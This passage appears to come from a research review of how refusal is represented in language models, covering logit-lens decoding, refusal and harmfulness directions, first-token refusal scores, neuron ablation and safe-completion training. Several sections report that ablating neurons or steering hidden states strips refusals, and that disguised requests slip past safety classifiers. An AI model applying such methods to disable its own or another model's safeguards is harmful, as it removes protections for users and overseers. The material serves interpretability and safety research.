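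Kazei found a much larger gap in Qwen3-1.7B. A probe fitted to hidden states before the final normalization separated refusals from wrong answers with 88.9% accuracy, and one fitted after it did so with 89.4%. Adding the first probe's direction to the hidden states switched 41% of the first words to refusal openers, while adding the second's at the same dose switched 92%. Kazei also optimized a vector directly to make refusal openers more probable, without using any examples of refusals. This vector was nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction and worked at much lower doses. At 0.3 times the length of the hidden state, it switched every first word, while the probe's direction switched 35%.

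This optimized vector is the experiment's closest equivalent to a token direction, since it was trained only to favor certain words. It changed the first word most efficiently, but judged refusals again leveled off at 30%. A researcher who compared vectors by first-token scores would have ranked it far above the probe's direction, though the two are equally limited in making the model refuse.

### How a depth limit excluded token control

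Arditi and colleagues anticipated this problem when they chose their refusal directions. For a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, they had 160 candidates. They compared these on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts using the first-token refusal score, which rises whenever refusal tokens become more probable, whatever the cause.

To qualify, a candidate had to meet three conditions:

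1. Adding it had to make the model favor refusal tokens on harmless prompts.
2. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.
3. It had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

From those that qualified, they picked the one whose ablation lowered the score most on harmful prompts.

The third condition excludes candidates that might only control words. Near the output, a direction can line up with the unembedding rows for "I" or "As". Ablating it would make those tokens less probable, so the refusal score would fall even if the model still refused in other words. Arditi and colleagues wanted a higher-level feature, so they ruled out the last fifth of the network. Kazei's direction comes from that region, and it controls words rather than refusal.

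The chosen directions came from between 26% and 78% of the way through the 13 models. Only the one for Qwen 72B is close to the limit, and the other 12 are at 65% or earlier. If candidates simply got better closer to the output, most of the chosen layers would be at the limit. In Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models, the chosen direction also came from the first template token after the request. The template fixes the next four tokens, and the reply begins only after them, so a direction found there is unlikely to be only preparation for the word "I".

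Still, the limit is a rule of thumb. A middle-layer direction could work mainly by causing later layers to make "I" more likely, and the first-token score would not reveal this. Llama 3 70B's direction barely met the first condition. On harmless prompts, it raised the average log-odds of a refusal token only to 0.13, which corresponds to a probability of about 53%. The check on complete replies is stronger evidence, but for harmless prompts it used only phrase matching, so a reply that said "I cannot" and then answered would have counted as a refusal.

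COSMIC, a method Siu and colleagues published in 2025, selects refusal directions by comparing hidden states, without using output tokens. It therefore can't favor a direction merely for making "I" a more likely first token, but researchers still have to read complete replies to find out what the direction does.

### Does the logit lens predict where steering works?

If decoded words reflect only the direct effect, the share of a steering vector's effect that is direct should matter a great deal. Two 2026 studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about how large that share is.

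Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can show in advance which concepts researchers can steer. Each concept was a family of prompts with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". At each layer, lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the lens's top token is the correct answer:

$$A(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{top token of } W_U\,\phi\!\left(h_\ell^{(i)}\right) = \text{correct answer } t_i\right].$$

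To steer toward an answer, Billa took the average hidden state on prompts with that answer and subtracted the average on prompts with other answers. Billa then added the difference to the hidden states on the other prompts and measured how much more probable the first answer became. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between a family's peak lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

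Some of the correlation comes from families where lens accuracy and the steering effect are both close to zero. One such family, in Gemma 2 2B, is directly relevant to safety. Its answers are "dangerous" and "safe", its lens accuracy was 0, and steering changed the answer's probability by 0.001. When Billa kept only families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three models but fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, where 9 and 12 families remained, respectively. Part of the remaining correlation may arise because, when a model already gives a word such as "Europe" a high probability, the lens tends to find it and a small amount of steering tends to make it the top prediction.

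Billa's explanation is that decoding is roughly additive, so the logits after steering are approximately the original logits plus the logits of the steering vector. This is the direct term in the equation above. Lens accuracy was zero for the first 70% to 80% of the network, and steering worked only in the late layers, where few layers remain to respond. In one demonstration with Gemma 2 2B, steering toward "Paris" at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben "in the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 had no effect.

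The same study gives more evidence that measuring a behavior is different from changing it. A trained probe could separate the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. The plain logit lens picked the best or nearly the best steering layer for four of five families, while the tuned lens did so for only one. The tuned lens corrects for what later layers usually add, and Billa suggests this makes it a worse guide to the direct effect of adding a vector.

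### Steering without decodable answers

Nadaf mostly found tasks where steering worked but the lens could not decode the answer, and had expected the opposite. The steering vectors were function vectors, which represent a task. To make one, Nadaf averaged hidden states over 15 prompts that included worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task.

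Testing 12 tasks on 6 models gave 72 cases. Steering counted as a success if its average accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as a success if, at its best layer, the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10% of unsteered prompts.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The two measures agree in 59 of 72 cases, but this gives Billa little support. Steering succeeded in nearly all the cases, so about 58 would agree by chance if the measures were unrelated. The lens barely helped predict which tasks steering would work on here.

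In some of the ten cases where steering worked without a decodable answer, steering accuracy was far higher than lens accuracy. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while lens accuracy never rose above 5.6%. A simplified tuned lens helped in only one case. Nadaf then trained a small nonlinear probe on the hidden states and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. The probe recovered information about the answers in five of the ten cases. When the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had to give a word's first letter, lens accuracy was 8.1%, the probe's was 91.2% and the control's was 34.6%.

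The five unresolved cases are weaker evidence than they seem because three of them involve naming an object's color. That task has so few possible answers that even the control put the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time, so a probe can't beat the control by much, whatever the hidden states contain.

The scoring may also inflate the gap. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. In the Llama capitals case, lens accuracy peaked at 7.8% across layers even after successful steering. If those layers include the last one, where the lens gives the model's own prediction, the capital was rarely a likely first token in replies that named it. Either the answer usually came later, or the lens was scored on a different token, such as the same word without a leading space.

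Another of Nadaf's results doesn't depend on this scoring. Function vectors for forming past tenses and plurals steered the model with over 90% accuracy, but decoding the vectors themselves gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. These vectors change what the model does next without favoring particular words.

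### How both results can hold

The two studies steered toward different kinds of target, at different depths, and measured success differently.

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| What the vector represents | One answer instead of another | A task |
| Where steering worked best | Late layers | Mostly the first half of the network |
| Lens test | Top token is correct | Correct token in the top ten for over 10% of prompts |
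| Steering test | Rise in one token's probability | Answer appears within a few generated tokens |

A vector for "Paris instead of London" is useful only if the model outputs "Paris". When it is added near the output, nearly all of its effect comes from the direct term, so the lens should predict whether it works. A vector for "name the capital" has to act before the layers that look up capitals, and the answer depends on the country in the prompt, so no fixed set of words could describe its effect. That effect comes through the second term, which the lens leaves out.

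The measurements are compatible, but Billa's advice is too general. Billa treats a peak lens accuracy below 0.05 as a sign that this kind of steering will have a negligible effect. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Nadaf found that steering reached 96% on the first-letter task, although lens accuracy was only 0.047 even when a correct token anywhere in the top ten counted. Steering can therefore change what a model does even when lens accuracy is low, though low accuracy may rule out pushing the model directly toward a word.

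Refusal usually begins with a predictable word, as Billa's answers do, but it is also a way of handling a request that can take many forms, as Nadaf's tasks can. The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues selected come from middle layers, where Billa found zero lens accuracy for every concept tested in detail. Steering there worked, although it should have failed if refusal behaved like "Paris instead of London".

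Billa also steered refusal in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, but this demonstration does not test whether lens accuracy predicts steering success. A refusal has no single correct token, so Billa replaced lens accuracy with separability, which is how accurately a layer's refusal direction separates the two groups of prompts. Separability and the change in the probability of complying both rose with depth, with a correlation of 0.945 over the eight layers where Billa steered. Completions for three prompts before and after steering showed that it could weaken refusals, but no judge scored a larger set of replies. Separability is also much more like a probe's accuracy than the lens's, and in the same study probe accuracy predicted steering success poorly for other concepts.

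### Decoding the directions for two kinds of refusal

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* decodes directions for both kinds of refusal at once. It uses closely matched prompts that GPT-4o-mini generated in sets of four, with 213 sets left after filtering. In one set, the prompts ask for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a resident of the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress, and the building's management office. The model should refuse the first because no such number exists and the second because it is private, but answer the other two.

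For each kind of refusal, knowledge and safety, the direction is the average difference between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. The two directions were most alike a quarter to halfway through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. At the final layer of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the researchers decoded the direction midway between the two, which promoted "sorry", "regret" and "currently" and suppressed "yes", "sure" and "certainly". They also decoded the difference between the two directions. Its knowledge end promoted words such as "Based" and "presently", and its safety end promoted "legal", "illegal" and "privacy".

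They conclude that the model first commits to refusing, through a component that both kinds share, and that later layers specify the reason. The decoded words fit this account but would also fit others. At the final layer, the hidden state mainly serves to select the next token, so any consistent difference between refused and answered prompts should decode to words that open refusals. Kazei's direction decodes to "as" for the same reason. "Privacy" could come from the subject of the requests, many of which concern private information, rather than from the model's reason for refusing.

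The researchers also kept only English words of 3 to 18 letters. This filter makes the lists easier to read but removes "I" and "As", two of the words that most often open refusals. A reader of the filtered list would see "sorry" and "regret" at the top and could not tell whether "I" had scored higher.

To test whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers added them to the hidden states for answerable prompts. Refusals became more common, most strongly in the fine-tuned Llama and least in the fine-tuned Gemma. In one matched pair of prompts, the component specific to knowledge refusals shifted the explanation toward uncertainty, and the component specific to safety refusals shifted it toward safety. But they steered at the earlier layer where the two directions were most alike, not at the final layer they had decoded, so the vectors that increased refusals were not the ones that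 decoded to "sorry" and "illegal". They also counted refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", so a model that apologized and then answered would have counted as refusing.

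## Refusals that use other words

Scoring refusals by their first token is quick, but the result depends on which tokens the researcher lists. The method may count a refusal as compliance if it opens with an unlisted word such as "Unfortunately", or count a helpful answer as a refusal because it opens with "I".

### The first-token refusal score

Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ at the first position of the reply, then convert the total to log-odds:

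$$P=\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}p_t,\qquad \text{score}=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A score of 0 means refusal tokens have half the probability. Log-odds spread out values close to 0 and 1, so a rise in $P$ from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the score from 2.2 to 4.6. Unlike the refusal evidence score, this score needs no compliance tokens, because every token outside the list of refusal tokens counts against refusal. For Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3, the list contains only "I". For Qwen it also contains "As", which opens "As an AI".

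Suppose that on some harmful request a model gives "I" a probability of 0.30, "Unfortunately" 0.45, "Sure" 0.10 and everything else 0.15, and that both "I" and "Unfortunately" would lead to a refusal. With only "I" on the list of refusal words, the score is log(0.30/0.70) = −0.85, which counts as no refusal even though the most probable first word, "Unfortunately", would lead to one. With both words on the list, the score is log(0.75/0.25) = +1.10.

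The same gap can distort the result of an intervention. Suppose that ablating a head moves 0.25 of the probability from "I" to "Unfortunately". The model is as likely to refuse as before, and the score that counts both words stays at 1.10. But the score that counts only "I" falls from −0.85 to −2.94, so the head appears to support refusal although it only affects the wording.

It is just as easy to mistake a helpful answer for a refusal. A model asked to write a diary entry might begin "I woke up early". If "I" has a probability of 0.80, the score is +1.39, higher than for the refusal above. Adding "Unfortunately" to the list creates more of these errors, since a helpful answer about a canceled train can also start with that word.

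Arditi and colleagues used this score to filter their prompts, dropping harmful ones that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0. With only "I" on the list, this filter would have dropped the harmful request in the example, even though the model refuses it. The score matches the expected behavior on all the remaining prompts, so it will tend to look more accurate on them than on prompts in general.

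### How much a single phrase misses

Habibi and colleagues labeled Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's complete replies to 11,000 prompts and found that "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals. But the log-probability of "I can't" separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.764. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

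Refusals that use other words can explain only part of that shortfall. If every prompt refused with "I can't" scored above every answered prompt, and every other refused prompt scored below them all, the AUROC would still be about 0.88. So some prompts that led to "I can't" must have scored below some that the model answered.

A calculation error may partly explain the 0.764 result. In one experiment, "I can't" has an average probability of 63% on harmful prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the log-probability cutoff of about −28 that Habibi and colleagues report elsewhere. If the cutoff reflects an error, 0.764 may understate how well the phrase works.

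Methods that look for stock phrases in the finished reply avoid this problem, but they also miss refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 90.0% of replies, while WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize refusals, agreed on 96.3%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a detector based on known openings missed 715 of 8,512 refusals, or 8.4%. The miss rate ranged from 2.5% to 20% across seven sets of replies, so an error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

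### Neurons that control the phrase more than the refusal

Even a list that works well on ordinary replies can fail after an intervention, because the intervention may change the model's wording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured how often this happens. They studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and looked for neurons that make the models refuse harmful text. Their search had four steps:

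1. They let each model reply in full to harmful and safe prompts and labeled the replies. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained one of 17 stock phrases, and GPT-4o checked the rest for refusals in other words. They kept the harmful prompts that the model refused and the safe prompts that it answered.
2. They used probes to narrow about a million neurons down to roughly 2,000 whose activations best separated the two groups.
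3. They replaced each leading candidate's activation with its average on safe prompts, and measured how much this lowered the total probability of the 17 phrases' first tokens on harmful prompts. They kept neurons whose effect clearly exceeded that of control neurons.
4. They silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice, to find backups that take over when the first set is missing.

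This procedure gave 48 to 130 neurons per model. The first step depends on complete replies, but the third depends on a first-token refusal score, so a neuron that only makes "I" or "Sorry" more likely could pass the third step.

To check for this, Li and colleagues silenced each model's whole set of neurons and counted refusals on 200 new questions, both by matching the 17 phrases and by having GPT-4o judge the complete replies. They divided the fall in judged refusals by the fall in phrase-matched refusals. A ratio near 1 means that both counts fell by about the same amount, while a ratio near 0 means that the model mostly lost its stock phrases and kept refusing in other words. They also calculated the ratio for a second set of 472 harmful requests, chosen because at least eight of the ten models refused them.

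| Model | Fall in phrase-matched refusals (points) | Fall in judged refusals (points) | Ratio | Ratio on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.5 | 15.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 28.0 | 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

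In Qwen3-VL-32B, phrase-matched refusals fell by 56 out of 200, but judged refusals fell by 9. The neurons had less than a quarter of the effect on judged refusals that they had in Qwen3-VL-2B, although counting phrases would make their effect look larger.

The ratio also depends on the questions, so it isn't a fixed property of the neurons. For Gemma-4-31B, it was 0.09 on one set and 0.97 on the other. A ratio well above 1, as for GLM on the second set, means counting phrases understated the effect. Some of the lost refusals may never have used a stock phrase, or some replies may have kept the phrase and then complied.

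Li and colleagues conclude that in eight of the ten models, silencing the neurons affected the decision to refuse on the second set. That count is generous because it includes Qwen3-VL-32B, where judged refusals fell by only about a third as much as the phrases did. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen3-VL-2B, where silencing the 48 chosen neurons reduced judged refusals of openly harmful requests from 93% to 6%, averaged over several kinds of accompanying image. A first-token score can therefore identify neurons that control refusal itself, but it can't distinguish them from neurons that control only the phrasing.

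### Replies that a list of openings can't classify

Some refusals have no typical opening to add to the list. Habibi and colleagues sorted refusals into four types: direct, redirecting, selective and correcting. Only the direct type has to begin by declining. A model asked to write an article about the poison in a vaccine might instead give a refusal that begins with "The", such as "The vaccine contains no poison. Its ingredients are...".

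*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge model written rules for difficult cases such as partial answers. A reply that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful content counts as compliance, while a reply that stays on topic but leaves out the details that would make it usable counts as a refusal. The first kind might open with "I must warn you" and the second with "Here is an overview", so a first-token score could mistake the first for a refusal and the second for compliance.

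People don't always agree on these cases either. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the annotators disagreed about replies that asked for clarification, corrected the premise of a question, or stated a limitation and then gave some help. WildGuard labeled these replies as refusals. In a check reported in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two researchers labeled 240 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones, and ended up calling 108 of them ambiguous or partial. Neither "refusal" nor "compliance" is a correct label for such replies. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, instead uses five categories: direct refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance and no real response.

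Other replies begin by complying and decline later. For example, a model might write, "I can help you write to your neighbor, but I won't include threats." *Refusal-Gated Decoding* calls this pattern "comply-then-refuse". Its detector can learn new refusal openings from examples, but only openings with at least 98% precision. "I can help" fails because it also begins ordinary answers. A longer list of openings can't solve this, because the first few words don't show that the model will decline.

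English token lists can also miss refusals in other languages. A Spanish refusal may begin "Lo siento", but "Lo" also begins many ordinary Spanish sentences. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* uses only English lists and suggests a separate list for each language.

Sometimes the user doesn't receive the model's own words. In one *RefusalBench* experiment, Anthropic's API returned most of its models' refusals marked as filtered content, so those refusals had no opening words to score.

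### Training that rewards partial answers

Gu and colleagues attributed the uniform openings of refusals to training that rewards the same phrase whatever the request. If so, training with a different reward could make refusals less uniform.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes such a change at OpenAI. The company had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5 it used safe-completion training, which teaches three kinds of reply: a direct answer when the request is harmless, a high-level answer without operational details when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives when the model can't safely give even partial help.

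During reinforcement learning, one model scores each reply's safety $s$ and another scores its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Suppose a stock refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a safe overview scores 1 and 0.6, and a full but dangerous answer scores 0 and 1. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the safe overview ranks first. If training rewarded the model only for refusing, the stock refusal would rank first. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so the reward favors more informative replies even when the model has to decline.

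Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers only safety information scores 2. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model scored more than a point higher for helpfulness and was about as safe as the other model. This is good evidence that more informative replies had replaced many bare refusals.

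One of the paper's examples shows why first-token scores may miss this change. A user asks for the electrical specifications of a pyrotechnic firing circuit. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, answered in full, but replied to a more suspicious-sounding version only with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5's reply to the first version began with "Sorry" and declined to give the specifications, then pointed to professional standards and offered safer help, such as a checklist of questions for suppliers.

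If the list includes both "Sorry" and "I", GPT-5's long reply and o3's single sentence are scored the same by their first tokens. If GPT-5 had begun with the professional standards and refused later, it would have scored as complying. Yuan and colleagues graded complete replies, so their results don't show how often safe-completion training changes the opening words. "Sorry" may well remain a common opening even as the rest of the reply changes.

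In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to produce similar replies by steering, without retraining. They asked models to respond to the same harmful prompts in two styles, one a single-sentence refusal alone and the other a single-sentence refusal followed by a reason and a safe alternative. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two styles to get a direction for adding explanations and alternatives, then removed its component along the refusal direction. During the reply, they gradually weakened the steering toward refusal and strengthened the steering toward alternatives. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave more safe replies with alternatives.

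Both styles begin with a refusal, so a first-token score would barely distinguish them. The hidden states that Kwon and colleagues compared come from the end of the chat template, before the model has written anything, yet they may already carry information about what will follow the refusal sentence. But the two styles also came from different instructions in the prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

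### Longer lists, whole phrases and several steps

Researchers can reduce these errors without reading every reply. The simplest remedy is a longer list, but each addition may also open helpful answers. A whole phrase is more specific than its first token. Habibi and colleagues calculated the probability of "I can't" one token at a time:

$$\log p(\text{I can't})=\log p(\text{I})+\log p(\text{can}\mid\text{I})+\log p(\text{'t}\mid\text{I can}).$$

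The score for "I can't" adds the probabilities of the phrase with a straight apostrophe and with a curly one, which are different tokens. This score separates "I can't" from "I can help" and "I woke up", whereas a score based on "I" alone treats all three the same. But it misses "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", which each need a separate calculation.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* takes a different approach, with many words tracked over many steps. Its word lists include phrases, but the method breaks each phrase into separate tokens and ignores their order. "Step 1" adds both "Step" and "1" to the compliance list. "I can't" and "You can" may put the token "can" on both lists. The researchers accept this as a simplification. At each step $t$ of the reply, they average the ten highest logits from each list and subtract:

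$$S_t=\text{average compliance logit}-\text{average refusal logit}.$$

A positive margin favors compliance. The subtraction matters because the two averages are highly correlated (0.979). In a subset of the data, the margin averaged over the reply predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal logits alone.

The main test used 720 replies from four chat models to harmful requests disguised in three ways. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled each reply as harmful or not. The margin before the first token predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.680. Averaging the margin over the first five tokens raised the AUROC to 0.771, and using the first step at which the margin turned negative gave 0.784.

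The first position can be misleading. With one type of disguise, 95% of the attempts on Llama failed, but the margin before the first token averaged +1.45, on the compliance side. Over the whole reply, it averaged −1.42.

Tracking several steps helps less than the main figures suggest. Matching refusal keywords predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.748, not far below the five-token score. The main figures also pool twelve combinations of model and disguise. When the researchers averaged the AUROCs calculated within each combination, they got 0.705 before the first token and 0.717 over the first five. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from differences between the combinations. For a single model and disguise, tracking five steps separates the replies barely better than using the first position alone. Averaging over the whole reply gave 0.750, but this requires a finished reply,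 which a judge could read instead.

The method worked worst on Qwen, with five-token AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.63. For two of the three disguises, Qwen's margin also tended to move the wrong way relative to a refusal direction in its hidden states. The researchers attribute this to their fixed word lists.

To test how much the choice of words matters, the researchers repeated the analysis on 60 Llama prompts with four changed lists: one without "Sorry", one with extra refusal words, one with extra compliance words and one with only five entries. The AUROC for the whole reply stayed between 0.964 and 0.989. Only a few of the 60 attempts had succeeded, so they treat the result as a sanity check.

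In the same test, changing the word list barely changed the ranking of the replies, which is all the AUROC measures. But the average margin before the first token ranged from −2.61 with the shortest list to +4.00 with the extra compliance words. Any measure that depends on when the margin turns negative, including the best single predictor in the main test, could therefore change with the list.

The researchers also built word lists from data, by finding words that were more common in harmful answers than in other replies, and words that were less common. Counting these words in finished replies gave an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.674 for the hand-picked words. But the other replies included answers to harmless questions, so the "refusal" words included "sleep", "cooking" and "solar", which identify harmless topics rather than refusals. When the researchers applied such lists to a model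 or disguise not used to build them, the AUROC fell to about 0.65.

Tracking also requires the logit of every listed token at every step, but a commercial API may return only the most probable tokens. When the researchers kept only the top 20 tokens at each step, about 3% or fewer of the refusal tokens remained, and the resulting margin had almost no positive correlation with the full margin.

With full access, tracking can detect a refusal that comes late in the reply if it uses words on the list. But if a model gives a safe overview and leaves out the dangerous details without mentioning the omission, there may be no refusal words at any step.

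## Safety computation that comes before refusal words

Word-based scores measure the end of the process that produces a refusal. Before a hidden state points toward "Sorry", the model has usually computed something that separates the request from harmless ones. Probes, patching and gradients can detect some of that earlier computation without relying on a list of refusal words.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

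Zhao and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the chat template that follows it. Both positions can attend to the whole request, so the hidden state at either one could carry information about all of it.

Most prompts can't show whether a hidden state represents harm or refusal, because the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. They took the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered, and measured which group each mistake was closer to. One version of the measure uses cosine similarity with the center $\mu$ of each group:

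$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

| Mistake | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last instruction token group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token group by whether the model refuses. They also checked the neighboring positions, and the last instruction token was the only one where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were both grouped by harmfulness in every model.

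They raise an objection to their own reading of the template token. The model may have misjudged these requests, in which case the hidden states at that token could still represent the model's mistaken judgment of harmfulness.

Computing a direction at the last instruction token has a problem too. If harmless prompts end in a question mark more often than harmful ones, the direction will partly measure punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of its 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained how far a prompt's hidden state lay along the harm direction. The direction also carried other information, because prompts' scores still correlated between models trained on the same recipe after the researchers subtracted the average for each ending. The mean correlation was 0.74 for most recipes. For the refusal direction,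 it was 0.73 to 0.80.

Steering gives stronger evidence than grouping does. In the test described earlier, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Their conference slides also give the results for harmful requests:

| Request | Change to the hidden states | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
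| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

In the last row, adding the refusal direction turns a correct "Certainly" into "No". The direction therefore pushes the model toward "No" even when that means denying that a harmful request is harmful, which the results for harmless requests left unclear. The harmfulness direction works against refusal phrasing in both of its rows.

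In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but they can still be causally linked. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that changing a model along one direction can alter the effect of another at right angles to it. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, presumably because later layers respond to apparent harm by producing a refusal.

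Because the harm and refusal signals are separate, a classifier can use the harm signal to detect harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. For some requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, the harm signal stayed strong although the refusal signal was weak. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the hidden states at the instruction token. On one group of disguised requests, it was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. A first-token refusal score would have shown only that the model was about to answer.

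### Early attention and late MLPs

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by token position, while Weng and colleagues separated them by component. Weng and colleagues studied 18 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To find where harm becomes readable, they trained probes on the vectors that attention and the MLPs add at each layer. Probes on attention outputs had the higher average AUROC in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in early layers. They also trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each addition. Adding the attention output made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, mostly in early layers, while adding the MLP output made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation. MLP outputs carry information about harm, but the residual stream may already contain it.

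The refusal writing score, again measured as the score on harmful prompts minus the score on harmless ones, was used to find where refusal words come from. The MLPs' total score exceeded attention's in all 18 instruction-tuned models. Post-training raised the MLP total in every pair but raised the attention total in only 12.

The MLPs also offset each other less after post-training. In base models, the reductions in some layers were 78% as large as the increases in others, compared with 32% in post-trained models. For attention, the reductions exceeded the increases in both.

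The MLPs' positive refusal writing also shifted toward the later layers. The last quarter of the network supplied 63.86% of it in the median instruction-tuned model, compared with 23.01% in the median base model, which is close to the 25% an even spread would give.

### How much of the late location comes from the measure

The two parts of this account use different methods. A probe is trained separately at each layer, so it can detect harm information along any direction. The refusal writing score relies on the unembedding, so it is biased toward late layers, as explained earlier.

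In a model with a real refusal signal, the score could overstate how much of that signal comes from late layers, even though Weng and colleagues found that the same kind of score did not favor late layers in the base models. Base models write little that is specific to refusal, so their 23% may reflect small fluctuations spread evenly over the network.

Changing the word list doesn't solve this. Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis in three models with four lists, including the single token "I" and lists built from each model's own replies. The final layer made the largest MLP contribution in 11 of 12 cases, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words, but every list still used the unembedding.

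A more important difference between the two groups of models is the prompt format. Weng and colleagues measured the instruction-tuned models at the end of a chat template and the base models at the end of a prompt without one. In a control experiment on six pairs, they gave both models in each pair the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and measured at the final colon.

| Pair | Total MLP refusal writing, base → tuned | Share from the last quarter, base → tuned |
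|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Post-training strengthened the MLPs' support for refusal words in all six pairs, but moved it toward the last quarter in only two. The jump from 23% to 64% seems to depend partly on the chat template, so it doesn't establish where post-training puts refusal in general.

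### What patching adds

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two stages are connected. In the patching experiment described earlier, they inserted attention outputs from harmful requests into selected middle layers during runs on matched harmless requests. They then repeated the experiment while holding the MLP outputs of selected later layers at their values from the unpatched harmless runs. If attention causes refusals through those MLPs, holding their outputs fixed should cancel the effect of the patch.

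A language model judged the complete replies. The table gives the number of refusals for 100 harmless requests, with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention patched | Attention patched, MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

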